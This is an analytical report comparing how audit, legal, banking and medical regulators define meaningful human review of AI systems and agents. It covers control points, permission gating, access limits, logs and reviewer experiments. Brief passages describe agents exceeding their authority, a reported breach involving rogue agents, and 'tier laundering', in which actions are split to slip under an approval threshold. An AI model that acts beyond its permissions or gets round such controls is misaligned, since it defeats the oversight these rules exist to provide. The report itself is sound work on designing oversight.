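Regulators agree most about accountability. It stays with the audit partner and the lawyer, and the Federal Reserve and the other American agencies write that it stays with the bank. The FDA's fourth criterion doesn't cover accountability. Holding someone accountable also doesn't determine how many of the 1,000 results anyone reads.

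The regulators also use several of the same words in different ways. In UK audit, "review" happens before anyone relies on the output. The Global Privacy Assembly is the international body of data protection authorities. Its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) uses "human review" to mean reconsidering a decision afterwards, when the person affected can give their side. A lender could truthfully promise "human review" in this sense even if nobody looked at a refusal until the applicant complained.

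The meaning of "independent" varies even more. A bank's validators must be independent enough of the model's developers to stay objective. For a clinician, independent review means forming a judgement without relying primarily on the software. For a lawyer, independent verification means checking the answer by means other than trusting the tool. A doctor who helped build the software could still independently review the basis of its recommendation, but a bank would struggle to show that someone who built a credit model could validate it objectively.

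Published comparisons cover only part of this subject. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) examines the two main European rules and concludes that Article 22 of the GDPR calls for a person who takes part in the decision, whereas an overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act can intervene without taking part in every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise interprets Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present.

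For the 1,000 loan applications, a bank could employ a well-trained supervisor who monitors the scores and can reverse any of them. This could be adequate oversight under Article 14, but any refusal the supervisor didn't consider would still be solely automated under Article 22. An officer who pressed a button 1,000 times without reading the files would formally be part of every decision, but would provide neither meaningful involvement nor effective oversight.

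The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. But Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that complying with banking law can count towards some of the Act's duties, but not human oversight. A bank whose credit officers already review its model's grades under capital law must therefore show separately that it meets the Act's oversight duty.

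### The case for different definitions

An auditor gives one opinion on a whole set of accounts, so a wrongly classified contract matters only if it contributes to a material misstatement. Each patient's treatment depends on a single recommendation, and correct results for other patients don't make up for a wrong one. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the auditor's sample is somewhat less well targeted, but 50 patients in 1,000 may get the wrong follow-up. It is reasonable to ask reviewers to read more when each error harms a different person.

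How much people read before AI tools were introduced also matters. Auditors have long tested samples, so a duty to read all 1,000 contracts would demand more of a team with an AI tool than of one without it. Clinicians, however, were already expected to know what was in a patient's record before treatment, so letting software replace that reading removes an existing check.

Some errors are also much easier to reverse than others. An auditor can correct a poor selection before signing the audit report, and a bank can reconsider a refusal, although the applicant may have lost a house purchase in the meantime, but a surgeon can't undo an unnecessary operation. Lawmakers sometimes require review only for the more harmful result. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a Washington state law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision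 that would deny a health care benefit. The law doesn't require this for approvals, presumably because a wrong denial may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price give another reason for rules to differ. Drawing on legal case studies and research on how people work with machines, they list the many roles a human might play and argue that lawmakers should choose among them deliberately. Someone whose job is to catch errors needs time and information, while someone who is there to hear an applicant's side needs the power to grant an exception but may not need to understand the model in detail.

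These are good arguments for treating tasks differently, but weaker ones for treating professions differently. The FRC requires a full reading in its board-minutes example but does not require anyone to read individual classifications in its contracts example. A bank could vary its review of loans in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of layered review, in which people monitor most cases and individually decide only those above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. If that is sensible for a lender, a lawyer should probably also have different rules for a £500 supply contract and a £50 million one.

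### The case for a common definition

Reviewers in every field need some of the same things. The Global Privacy Assembly resolved to promote "a common understanding" of meaningful oversight and listed what may affect it. Reviewers should have enough expertise, time and information, and a manageable workload. They should know whether their job is to assess a decision, accept or reject a recommendation, or treat the output as one consideration among many. They should be able to act before harm occurs and disagree without fear of repercussions, and their employer should judge them on how diligently they review, not on what they decide.

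Nothing in this list is specific to data protection. An audit manager with 1,000 contracts to review in one afternoon is short of time, as is a loan officer with 200 applications a day. The Global Privacy Assembly also suggests slipping incorrect decisions into reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, a test any employer could use. A clinic could plant 20 wrong recommendations among its 1,000 and intercept any that a clinician accepted before they reached a patient. A reviewer who caught 18 would be doing something useful under any local definition of review, unlike one who caught three.

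A common definition would also help firms with several regulators, and suppliers that sell one tool to several professions. It would make promises of human review easier to compare. A customer who reads that "a person reviews our AI's decisions" can't now tell whether someone reads every case, a sample or only the complaints.

It is hard to say how precise a definition of meaningful human review could be. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) notes that rules could go into endless detail, even setting the reviewer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Its alternative is to test whether the oversight works. The Global Privacy Assembly accepts in its resolution that the type of oversight depends on the context and the possible effects of the decision. It also accepts that meaningful oversight may be impossible where a system makes too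 many decisions too quickly, and suggests alternatives for those cases, such as analysing samples. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained on the resolution.

A shared definition is therefore more likely to work for the reviewer's working conditions than for how much the reviewer must read. A reviewer needs expertise, time and authority whether they read 60 items or 1,000. Any single required percentage would be too high for the auditor's contracts or too low for the clinician's patients.

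Standards bodies are already drafting common texts. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft international standard for all types of organisations. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing an *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its part on human oversight covers terminology and requirements and is "not specific to any particular sector". BSI released the British version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as a draft for comment on 30 July.

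If the European Commission formally recognises the finished European standard, high-risk systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. This would give makers of credit-scoring software a strong reason to adopt it. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include auditing a company's accounts or summarising contracts for a buyer, so makers of tools for those tasks wouldn't have that reason.

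## AI agents: control points, permission to act and forbidden actions

When an AI system scores or summarises 1,000 items overnight, a person can review the results in the morning before anyone acts on them. An AI agent might have sent 1,000 letters by then, and a reviewer may find a mistake only after the recipients have the letters.

Regulators have responded to AI agents by asking for control points, forbidding certain actions, leaving agents out of existing guidance, or giving agents more independence in stages.

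### How errors build up over several steps

In most agents, a language model directs the work, a role the FRC calls the orchestrator. The model interprets the goal, plans the work, combines the results and manages any repeated steps. A mistake in any of these tasks affects everything that follows. Suppose an auditor asks an agent to check that a company recorded its December sales in the right year, and the agent takes this to mean sales invoiced in December. It could correctly match every December invoice to a delivery note but never check the January invoices for goods delivered in December.

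An agent can also drift from its goal during a task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the agent may have to compress its instructions and earlier work several times. The FRC warns that this can gradually change the meaning of the original prompt. For example, "Check contracts over £50,000, including any amended this year" might become "check contracts over £50,000".

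An agent that rarely makes an error on any single step can still often make one over a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 20 without an error only 67% of the time (0.98^20). Its success rate would be higher if later steps corrected earlier errors. But a trivial error can also become a serious one as other components process it, which the FRC calls amplification risk.

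Repeated summarizing can change information even when every component works properly. A director's remark that a customer "may struggle to pay" might become "is unlikely to pay" in one summary and "is expected to default" in the next. A reviewer who reads only the last summary has no reason to doubt it.

Late review can also waste work. If the agent goes wrong at step 3 and the auditor finds out at step 20, the agent may have to repeat 17 steps. The FRC therefore recommends timely checks during the work and suggests that designers remove unnecessary steps, since each one can introduce distortion.

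### Where to place control points

The FRC leaves it to the firm's professional judgement where to place control points. A firm may consider where the agent is most likely to go wrong, how much human oversight would help, and how badly an unnoticed error would affect the audit. The firm can use its tests of the agent to help identify where errors are most likely.

For the agent that checks December sales, a control point after planning might take the auditor two minutes and would probably reveal any misunderstanding of the goal. A second control point, before the agent emails anyone outside the firm, would prevent a mistaken request from reaching the client's customers. Hourly stops would be less useful because they might interrupt the agent while it is matching invoices, when the auditor has little to judge. They could still catch an agent that keeps repeating the same step.

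Control points are easier to place if the agent always performs the same task. The designers can then fix the sequence of steps, test each one and put a control point after the riskiest. If the agent plans its own work, they can't know the steps in advance and would have to attach control points to kinds of action, such as emailing outsiders or changing the company's records.

The firm also has to decide what makes the agent stop. A prompt that tells the model to ask before sending an email works only if the model follows it. The FRC describes fixed rules about which tools a system may use and when it needs a person's authorisation. Ordinary software can enforce such rules, for example by blocking emails that haven't been approved. This is safer because agents don't always stay within their limits. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers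 and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) mentions a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved rogue agents developed by OpenAI.

The usefulness of a control point depends on the information it gives the person reviewing the action. A message that reads "Send email? Yes/No" leaves an auditor to guess what the agent has done so far. To make a real decision, the auditor needs to see the draft, the recipient, the records behind it and the reason for sending it.

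### When the agent decides whether to ask

In the FRC's contract-selection example, the control points are "dynamic" because they occur only when the tool has low confidence and refers a question to the auditor. This makes good use of the auditor's time, but it misses errors the tool makes with high confidence.

Suppose the model makes 5,000 evaluations and gets 100 of them wrong. It flags 150 as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the auditor decides all 150 correctly. That removes 60 errors, but nobody examines the other 40. The auditor may well think highly of the tool, because two in five of the flagged evaluations were wrong and nothing gave the auditor reason to doubt the rest.

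In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that language models tended to overstate their confidence when asked to give it as a number. Newer models may do better, but an audit firm needs to know how its own tool performs on contracts.

The FRC's hypothetical firm tests its tool on ambiguous contracts, which shows whether the tool asks when a competent person would also hesitate. These tests don't measure how often the tool misreads a clause that any accountant would understand. To measure that, the firm should test the tool on contracts with known answers and count the wrong answers it gives without asking. In the example above, there are 40 of these out of 4,850, or about 0.8%.

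The firm could make the tool ask more often. If 600 questions covered 85 of the 100 errors, only 15 would remain. But the tool would have been right in the other 515 cases, and an auditor who keeps confirming correct answers may stop thinking about them.

It is better to add some triggers for human review that don't depend on the model's confidence. Ordinary software can check outputs against fixed rules and, for example, refer every contract worth more than £5 million to a person. The FRC also suggests having a second model review the first one's work, or having a model attempt the same task several times. A person could then look at any case where the answers differ. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

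### Actions that lawyers may not leave to an agent

The State Bar of California leaves less to judgement. The California Supreme Court asked it to address agentic AI in its 2026 guidance, and it names several things that lawyers must not let an agent do:

- file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf autonomously;
- send client information outside the firm autonomously, including in messages, filings and data transfers, without appropriate safeguards and human review;
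- make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review".

The first restriction applies only to what an agent does "autonomously". The State Bar also requires a lawyer to review and approve every document before filing. If a lawyer has read and approved a claim, an agent could probably upload it to the court's website, since it would only carry out the lawyer's decision. If the court's clerk then asks about a missing form and the agent answers by itself, the lawyer has departed from the guidance even if the answer is correct.

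The State Bar adds that the more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must arrange. This could seem self-defeating, because firms often give an agent more autonomy to spend less time supervising it. It also appears to conflict with the FRC's view that good test results can justify lighter review.

The State Bar wants enough oversight to keep professional judgement with the lawyer, which doesn't always mean more reading, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A lawyer could let an agent sort 10,000 documents by date and author without checking each one, as long as the agent can't delete or send any of them. The lawyer would have to be much more involved in deciding which documents to withhold from the other side, because that is a legal judgement.

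Access to information is a separate danger. An agent may have continuous access to a firm's email, calendars and client files, and could use a settlement figure from one client's file in a letter for another. The State Bar tells lawyers to evaluate and limit this access. An agent that can open only one client's folder can't make this mistake, so nobody has to catch it in a draft.

The guidance also bars junior lawyers from using an agent in a way that violates their own duties, even if a supervisor directs it. An associate who is told to let the agent file overnight must therefore judge independently whether that is allowed.

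### Oregon's advice on agents that talk to new clients

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) covers chatbots that law firms use for marketing and to take on clients. Under the opinion, the duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of the chatbot they use. The opinion also applies the rule on supervising nonlawyers, treating the chatbot's supplier as an outside provider. Lawyers must ensure that the supplier performs competently and protects confidential information, and they might check its references, security policies and hiring practices.

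Even a good supplier's chatbot can say something wrong to a visitor, so the Oregon State Bar also recommends checks on what the chatbot does. If a conversation might have led someone to believe that the firm represents them, it would be prudent for the system to automatically notify a responsible lawyer, who can then promptly review it. The firm may delegate this review to trained staff. A lawyer should also interview each prospective client before taking them on.

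This review happens after the event, which can work for conversations because a lawyer can write the next day to correct a misunderstanding. The bar is more cautious about agents. In its example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of engaging a person as a client. The agent creates other agents to collect the person's details, draft an engagement letter and enter the information in the firm's system. If sending the letter would serve the goal, the agent might send it without consulting the lawyer.

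In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes. The letter could therefore give the lawyer duties towards a stranger, who might be in a dispute with one of the firm's existing clients. The Oregon State Bar concludes that it "would be prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions.

A careful firm in either state would hold the engagement letter for approval, but Oregon lawyers have more freedom to do otherwise. Under California's guidance, lawyers "must not" allow autonomous filing, whereas an Oregon lawyer who lets an agent send letters has ignored a recommendation. The Oregon lawyer is still responsible for supervising the work and, if the letter causes harm, will find it hard to argue that nobody foresaw the harm.

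### American bank guidance leaves agents out

The Federal Reserve and the other two bank agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 model risk guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers have to resolve many of their concerns about agents on their own.

Oddly, the exclusion means that the guidance does not cover an agent that takes a conventional credit score, asks the applicant for payslips, decides that they are genuine and issues the loan. The guidance does cover the score itself, whether an agent uses it or an experienced officer reads every file.

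In April, the OCC promised a request for information on agentic AI, generative AI and model risk management in general. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

Examiners have been asking banks about these systems anyway. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that they ask how banks govern AI, how they manage suppliers and whether they have kill switches to shut systems down. By October, they were also asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand and colleagues. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

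### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, fills part of the gap. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what American law calls artificial intelligence. The framework is for the OCC's own examiners and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

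In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to focus more on what could happen if an agent fails or someone misuses it than on how technically sophisticated it is. A simple, rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under this approach, giving an agent a new permission can change its risk even if the model behind it stays the same.

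Morrison Foerster summarises the two kinds of human involvement that the OCC describes:

- With a human in the loop, a person generally reviews and approves an output or action before the bank uses it or carries it out.
- With a human *on* the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The OCC defines "human in the loop" more narrowly than the FRC, whose definition also includes a person who only gives the system directions. A bank can choose between approving an agent's actions and monitoring them, based on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, how many actions it takes and how easily the bank can reverse them.

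A bank might use one agent to refund disputed fees of up to $50 and another to close accounts it suspects of fraud. The bank can reverse a mistaken refund, and there may be thousands a day, so monitoring is reasonable. A customer whose account closes by mistake may miss a rent payment, so a person should probably approve each closure.

The "practical ability" condition is useful because without it a bank could appoint a monitor who can't act in time. For example, an employee whose screen updates once an hour may have full authority to stop the refund agent but would learn of a fault only after it had issued hundreds of refunds.

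The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The footnote doesn't describe what the person checked, so a bank can't use it as an example of how much review is enough.

### Other financial regulators

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed AI agents in its December 2025 annual report on regulatory oversight. It warned that agents might act without a person's validation and approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. It also noted that a long chain of steps can be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them, but created no new rules.

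The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has relied on its general rules. In January 2026 it launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term, including through agents that act for consumers. These agents raise a different problem from a bank's own agents, because the customer is the one who should approve an action, such as moving savings to another bank, and may not understand the product or the agent.

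The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk cover agents along with other forms of AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can access and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI in 2024, before agents were common. For high-risk uses such as investment advice, the Commission expects a person to check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client. This suits a model that writes advice, but for an agent that buys the shares itself, the equivalent would be a check before it places the order. The circular doesn't specify such a check.

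### Utah's prescription pilot

An agent can also gain independence gradually, as people review its early work. Utah began a pilot of this kind in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The state agreed to relax some of its rules for the pilot. A patient answers the system's questions, and if the renewal seems safe, the system sends it to a pharmacy. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs but excludes pain medication, injections and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

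Under the terms announced in January, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they take effect. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without prior approval, and doctors check its work afterwards. The company has said that the system refers uncertain cases to a doctor, so the later stage depends partly on how well the system identifies those cases.

Counting each class separately is sensible, because good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about thyroid drugs. But 250 renewals is a small sample for finding rare mistakes. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. A system that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250, but would make about 100 over 100,000 renewals.

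The doctors' findings matter more than the number of renewals they read. If they had to correct 20 of the 250 renewals in a class, that class should not move to the next stage just because they have read all 250. A major update to the model would be a good reason to start the count again.

The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening device, had to show in a trial how it performed before clinics could use it. In Utah, the first patients receive real prescriptions while doctors are still finding out how well the system works, so the early reviews have to protect those patients as well as test the software.

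Later checks can still prevent harm if they are quick. A doctor who reads a prescription renewal the same evening may be able to cancel it before the patient collects the drug, but after a month the doctor can only follow up with the patient.

The FDA has no separate rule for agents, although its August 2026 discussion paper raises the question. The existing exemption for decision support is unlikely to cover an agent that renews prescriptions on its own, because such an agent neither supports a health care professional nor gives one a recommendation. Utah can relax its state rules but can't waive federal medical device law.

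### An agent that drafts, sends and files

A single task makes the differences between these rules clearer. A customer owes a supplier $8,000, and the supplier's law firm gives the job to an agent. The agent reads the supplier's records, drafts a demand for payment, emails it to the customer, files a claim with the court when no money arrives and answers the court's questions. It makes one mistake at the beginning. The customer has already paid $3,000 but used an old invoice number, so the agent doesn't connect the payment with the debt.

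A bank could use a similar agent to collect an overdue loan. An audit firm could use one to ask a company's customers how much they owe and save their replies in the audit file.

| Step | Lawyer in California | Lawyer in Oregon | US national bank | UK audit firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the records | No stop, but the lawyer must limit the agent's access | No stop, but the lawyer must make sure client information is secure | No stop, if the bank has permitted this access | No stop required |
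| Drafts the letter | No stop while drafting | No stop while drafting | No stop required | A control point if the firm chooses one |
| Sends the letter | Must stop for human review | Should stop for a lawyer's approval | The bank chooses approval or monitoring | The firm chooses the control point, but the auditor must keep control of the request |
| Files the result | Must stop for a lawyer's review and approval | Should stop for a lawyer's approval | If it files a court claim, the lawyers' duties apply | The firm chooses, and the team reviews the file later |
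| Answers the court | The agent may not do this on its own | Should stop for a lawyer's approval | The lawyers' duties apply | Does not arise |

Oregon's opinion is about new clients, so its column extends the advice on autonomous actions to other legal work. ISA (UK) 505, the standard on external confirmations, requires auditors to keep control of confirmation requests, including designing and sending them. An auditor who lets an agent choose the recipients and send the requests unsupervised would struggle to show that control.

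The Californian lawyer has two chances to find the missing $3,000, before the letter is sent and before the claim is filed. The lawyer will probably find the payment by comparing the demand with the supplier's bank statements, but will approve the wrong amount if the review covers only the demand's wording and legal basis. The second review may be weaker than the first, because the lawyer remembers having already approved the figure.

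If the customer replies to the letter with proof of payment, the supplier has another chance to avoid filing a mistaken claim. The supplier loses that chance if an agent misclassifies the reply as an excuse and files the claim anyway. Any dispute about the amount would therefore be a sensible trigger for a control point, however confident the agent is.

An email can be harder to reverse than a court filing. The supplier can withdraw the claim, although it may lose the court fee and the customer may have paid a lawyer. But if the agent attaches another client's file to the first email, nobody can make the recipient forget what it contained. California's restriction on sending client information covers this mistake, while a rule that covered only court filings would not.

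### The case against approving every step

A cautious firm might make the agent ask permission for every step. If each debt takes 40 steps and the agent handles 15 debts a day, someone receives 600 requests a day. Reviewing them would take ten hours at a minute each, or 100 minutes at ten seconds each, but ten seconds is only enough to see what kind of request it is. Most requests will be for harmless steps, such as opening an invoice, and a person who has approved 590 of them may well approve the one that attaches the wrong file.

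The reviewer could use the same 100 minutes for a much better review. Suppose the agent sends 15 letters and files five claims a day. If it stopped only for these 20 actions, the reviewer would have five minutes for each, enough to compare the amount with the client's records.

Some critics reject approval altogether. SiliconANGLE's *It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) calls it "a comforting fiction" that people can supervise AI one decision at a time, because systems now make millions of decisions per second. This is a good argument about fraud checks on card payments, but a weak one about an agent that files five claims a day. Most of the actions that lawyers' regulators restrict happen at about that slower pace.

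Many errors begin in steps that look harmless, which is a fair argument for approving every step. The agent lost the $3,000 while reading records, long before it sent anything. But approving its request to open the bank statement wouldn't have helped, because the request was proper and the mistake came afterwards. A list of the payments the agent couldn't match would have given the reviewer something to check.

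*Agentic Accountability*, a paper on oversight of individual actions, offers a more systematic way to choose. It sorts an agent's actions into four tiers, from full automation to prohibition, according to how much is at stake and whether the action is reversible. For the debt agent, reading an invoice would be automatic, sending a letter would need approval, and answering the court might be forbidden.

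The paper also identifies a weakness in any such scheme, "tier laundering", in which several low-risk actions combine into a high-risk one. If an agent needs approval for payments over $1,000, it could make ten payments of $900 without approval. It may do so without intending to avoid the rule, simply because it was told to pay in instalments. A daily limit on total payments would catch this. It is harder to catch an agent that looks up a debtor's employer, finds a phone number and leaves a message there about the debt, because there is no running total to limit.

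### Limits, reversible actions and logs

Restricting an agent's access is often better than asking people to approve its use of that access. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this approach for the company's coding agent. Anthropic confined the agent to certain files and network connections and let it work freely within those limits, which reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. A law firm could similarly give an agent access to only one client's folder and an email account that can write only to that client's debtors.

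Limits on an agent's access have to be narrow to be useful, but they also make the agent less capable. For example, an agent that can't see one of a supplier's bank accounts won't find a payment sent there. The firm then has to decide whether to widen the agent's access or have a person check that account.

Firms can also make actions easier to undo. The agent's letters could wait in an outbox for an hour, and files it deletes could remain recoverable for a month. A delay helps only if someone checks the agent's work during it, so letters written at night, when no one is checking, would still go out unreviewed.

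A cap on the number of actions limits the damage an agent can do when nobody is watching. An agent that may send at most 20 letters a day can't send 1,000 overnight. A kill switch is less dependable by itself, because someone has to notice the problem first. If the agent sends five letters a minute and an employee takes 12 minutes to react, it will have sent 60 letters.

Logs don't prevent mistakes, but they let a firm find out whom a mistake affected. If the agent misread one payment reference, the firm can search for other debts where it made the same mistake. The log should record what the agent read, what it proposed, who approved it and what the agent then did. Separate software should write the log, so that the firm doesn't depend on the agent's own record of its work.

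All these measures deal with mistakes and unauthorised actions. They wouldn't stop the agent from sending an accurate, lawful demand to a customer the supplier would rather keep. Someone who knows the supplier has to decide whether to demand the money at all, and a control point before the first letter lets them make that decision.

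## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A person at a control point can stop an AI system's mistake only if they notice it. Researchers test whether people notice mistakes by giving them outputs that contain known errors and counting how many they correct. Reviewers also change outputs that were right, so a firm needs to know how often that happens too.

### When review reduces errors

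Let *e* be the share of an AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *w* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. After review, the share of wrong outputs is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. If all errors are equally harmful, review helps only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*.

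Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 letters and gets 50 of them wrong. If the reviewer corrects half of the wrong letters but spoils 3% of the right ones, review removes 25 errors and adds about 29, raising the error rate from 5% to about 5.4%.

The reviewer's task gets harder as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to correct a wrong output than to spoil a right one | Highest tolerable *w* if the reviewer corrects half the errors |
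|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

A reviewer who improves the work of a poor tool can therefore damage the work of a good one without becoming any less skilled.

Some errors do more harm than others. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as recalling a healthy woman for more tests, a radiologist who catches half of the cancers the software misses can order quite a few unnecessary recalls and still reduce the total harm. But a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning adds a missed cancer, which is the more harmful error.

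For some checks, *w* is close to zero. A lawyer who looks up a cited case in a database will hardly ever conclude that a real case is fake, so the check takes time but almost never makes a brief worse. The courts' requirement that lawyers verify citations therefore meets the condition much more easily than a rule that loan officers must second-guess credit scores.

The condition compares AI that has a reviewer with AI that doesn't. Many experiments instead compare people working with and without AI. This shows whether AI helps people, but to learn whether people improve on the AI, researchers also have to measure how the AI performs alone.

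### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A mammography experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 is still one of the clearest measurements of both kinds of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

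| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the first two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Since 70% of the suggestions were right, somebody who copied them all would have been more accurate than the first two groups and nearly as accurate as the third. Even the very experienced radiologists rejected about 18% of the right suggestions. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 80%, compared with 95% for the system.

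These figures probably overstate how badly the radiologists performed. Two competent radiologists may choose neighbouring categories for the same mammogram, and the difference doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Radiologists who used a system with few errors might also learn to overrule it less.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a more recent trial that used real advice from a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the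 recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. The gap in diagnostic accuracy understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group had no inserted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians with flawed advice got only about 62% of the altered cases right.

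The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Some of the correct diagnoses may therefore have come from physicians who never saw the error. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians offered flawed advice would have done better on their own.

Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, did compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that correct AI support made the professionals far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Some of them must therefore have abandoned a right answer they would otherwise have given.

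Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians took part, and the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model therefore lost most of the advantage it could have given them, by ignoring its good answers or by asking it poor questions.

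### Radiologists who overrule the software

Radiologists are sometimes good at rejecting wrong outputs. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. In 52 of those 76, the software had missed something.

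This is reassuring about the errors that most of the radiologists noticed, but it leaves out the errors that most of them accepted, because those never appear among the disagreements. The radiologists' agreement with each other also rose when they had the software, from a score of 0.52 per examination to 0.74. Greater agreement can mean greater accuracy, but it can also mean that several people have copied the same mistake. A hospital that asks a second radiologist to confirm a result gains less if both have seen the same AI output.

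*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how radiologists check an AI with how they check a colleague. In double reading, a second radiologist examines a mammogram after a first has given an opinion. The study replaced the first radiologist with AI for some of the readings. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI as if it came from a radiologist.

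The second readers were therefore better at correcting the AI, but the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%). At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, the AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but wrongly flagged more healthy women, and the second readers' greater scepticism did not fully make up for these extra errors. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

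Experience affects both how much radiologists gain from AI and how well they resist its wrong advice. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI raised the accuracy of junior residents (doctors training as radiologists) from 75.8% to 78.9% and of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants improved from 82.3% to 83.9%, which was not statistically significant. The Singapore study and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggest that the doctors who benefit most from AI advice are also the least able to tell when it is wrong, which makes them a poor choice as the only check on it.

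### Lenders and auditors who depart from good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI, which is one purpose of Article 14 of the AI Act. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment from 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany:

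1. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". They added up numbers for five minutes, and also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300. They could repay as much or as little as they liked.
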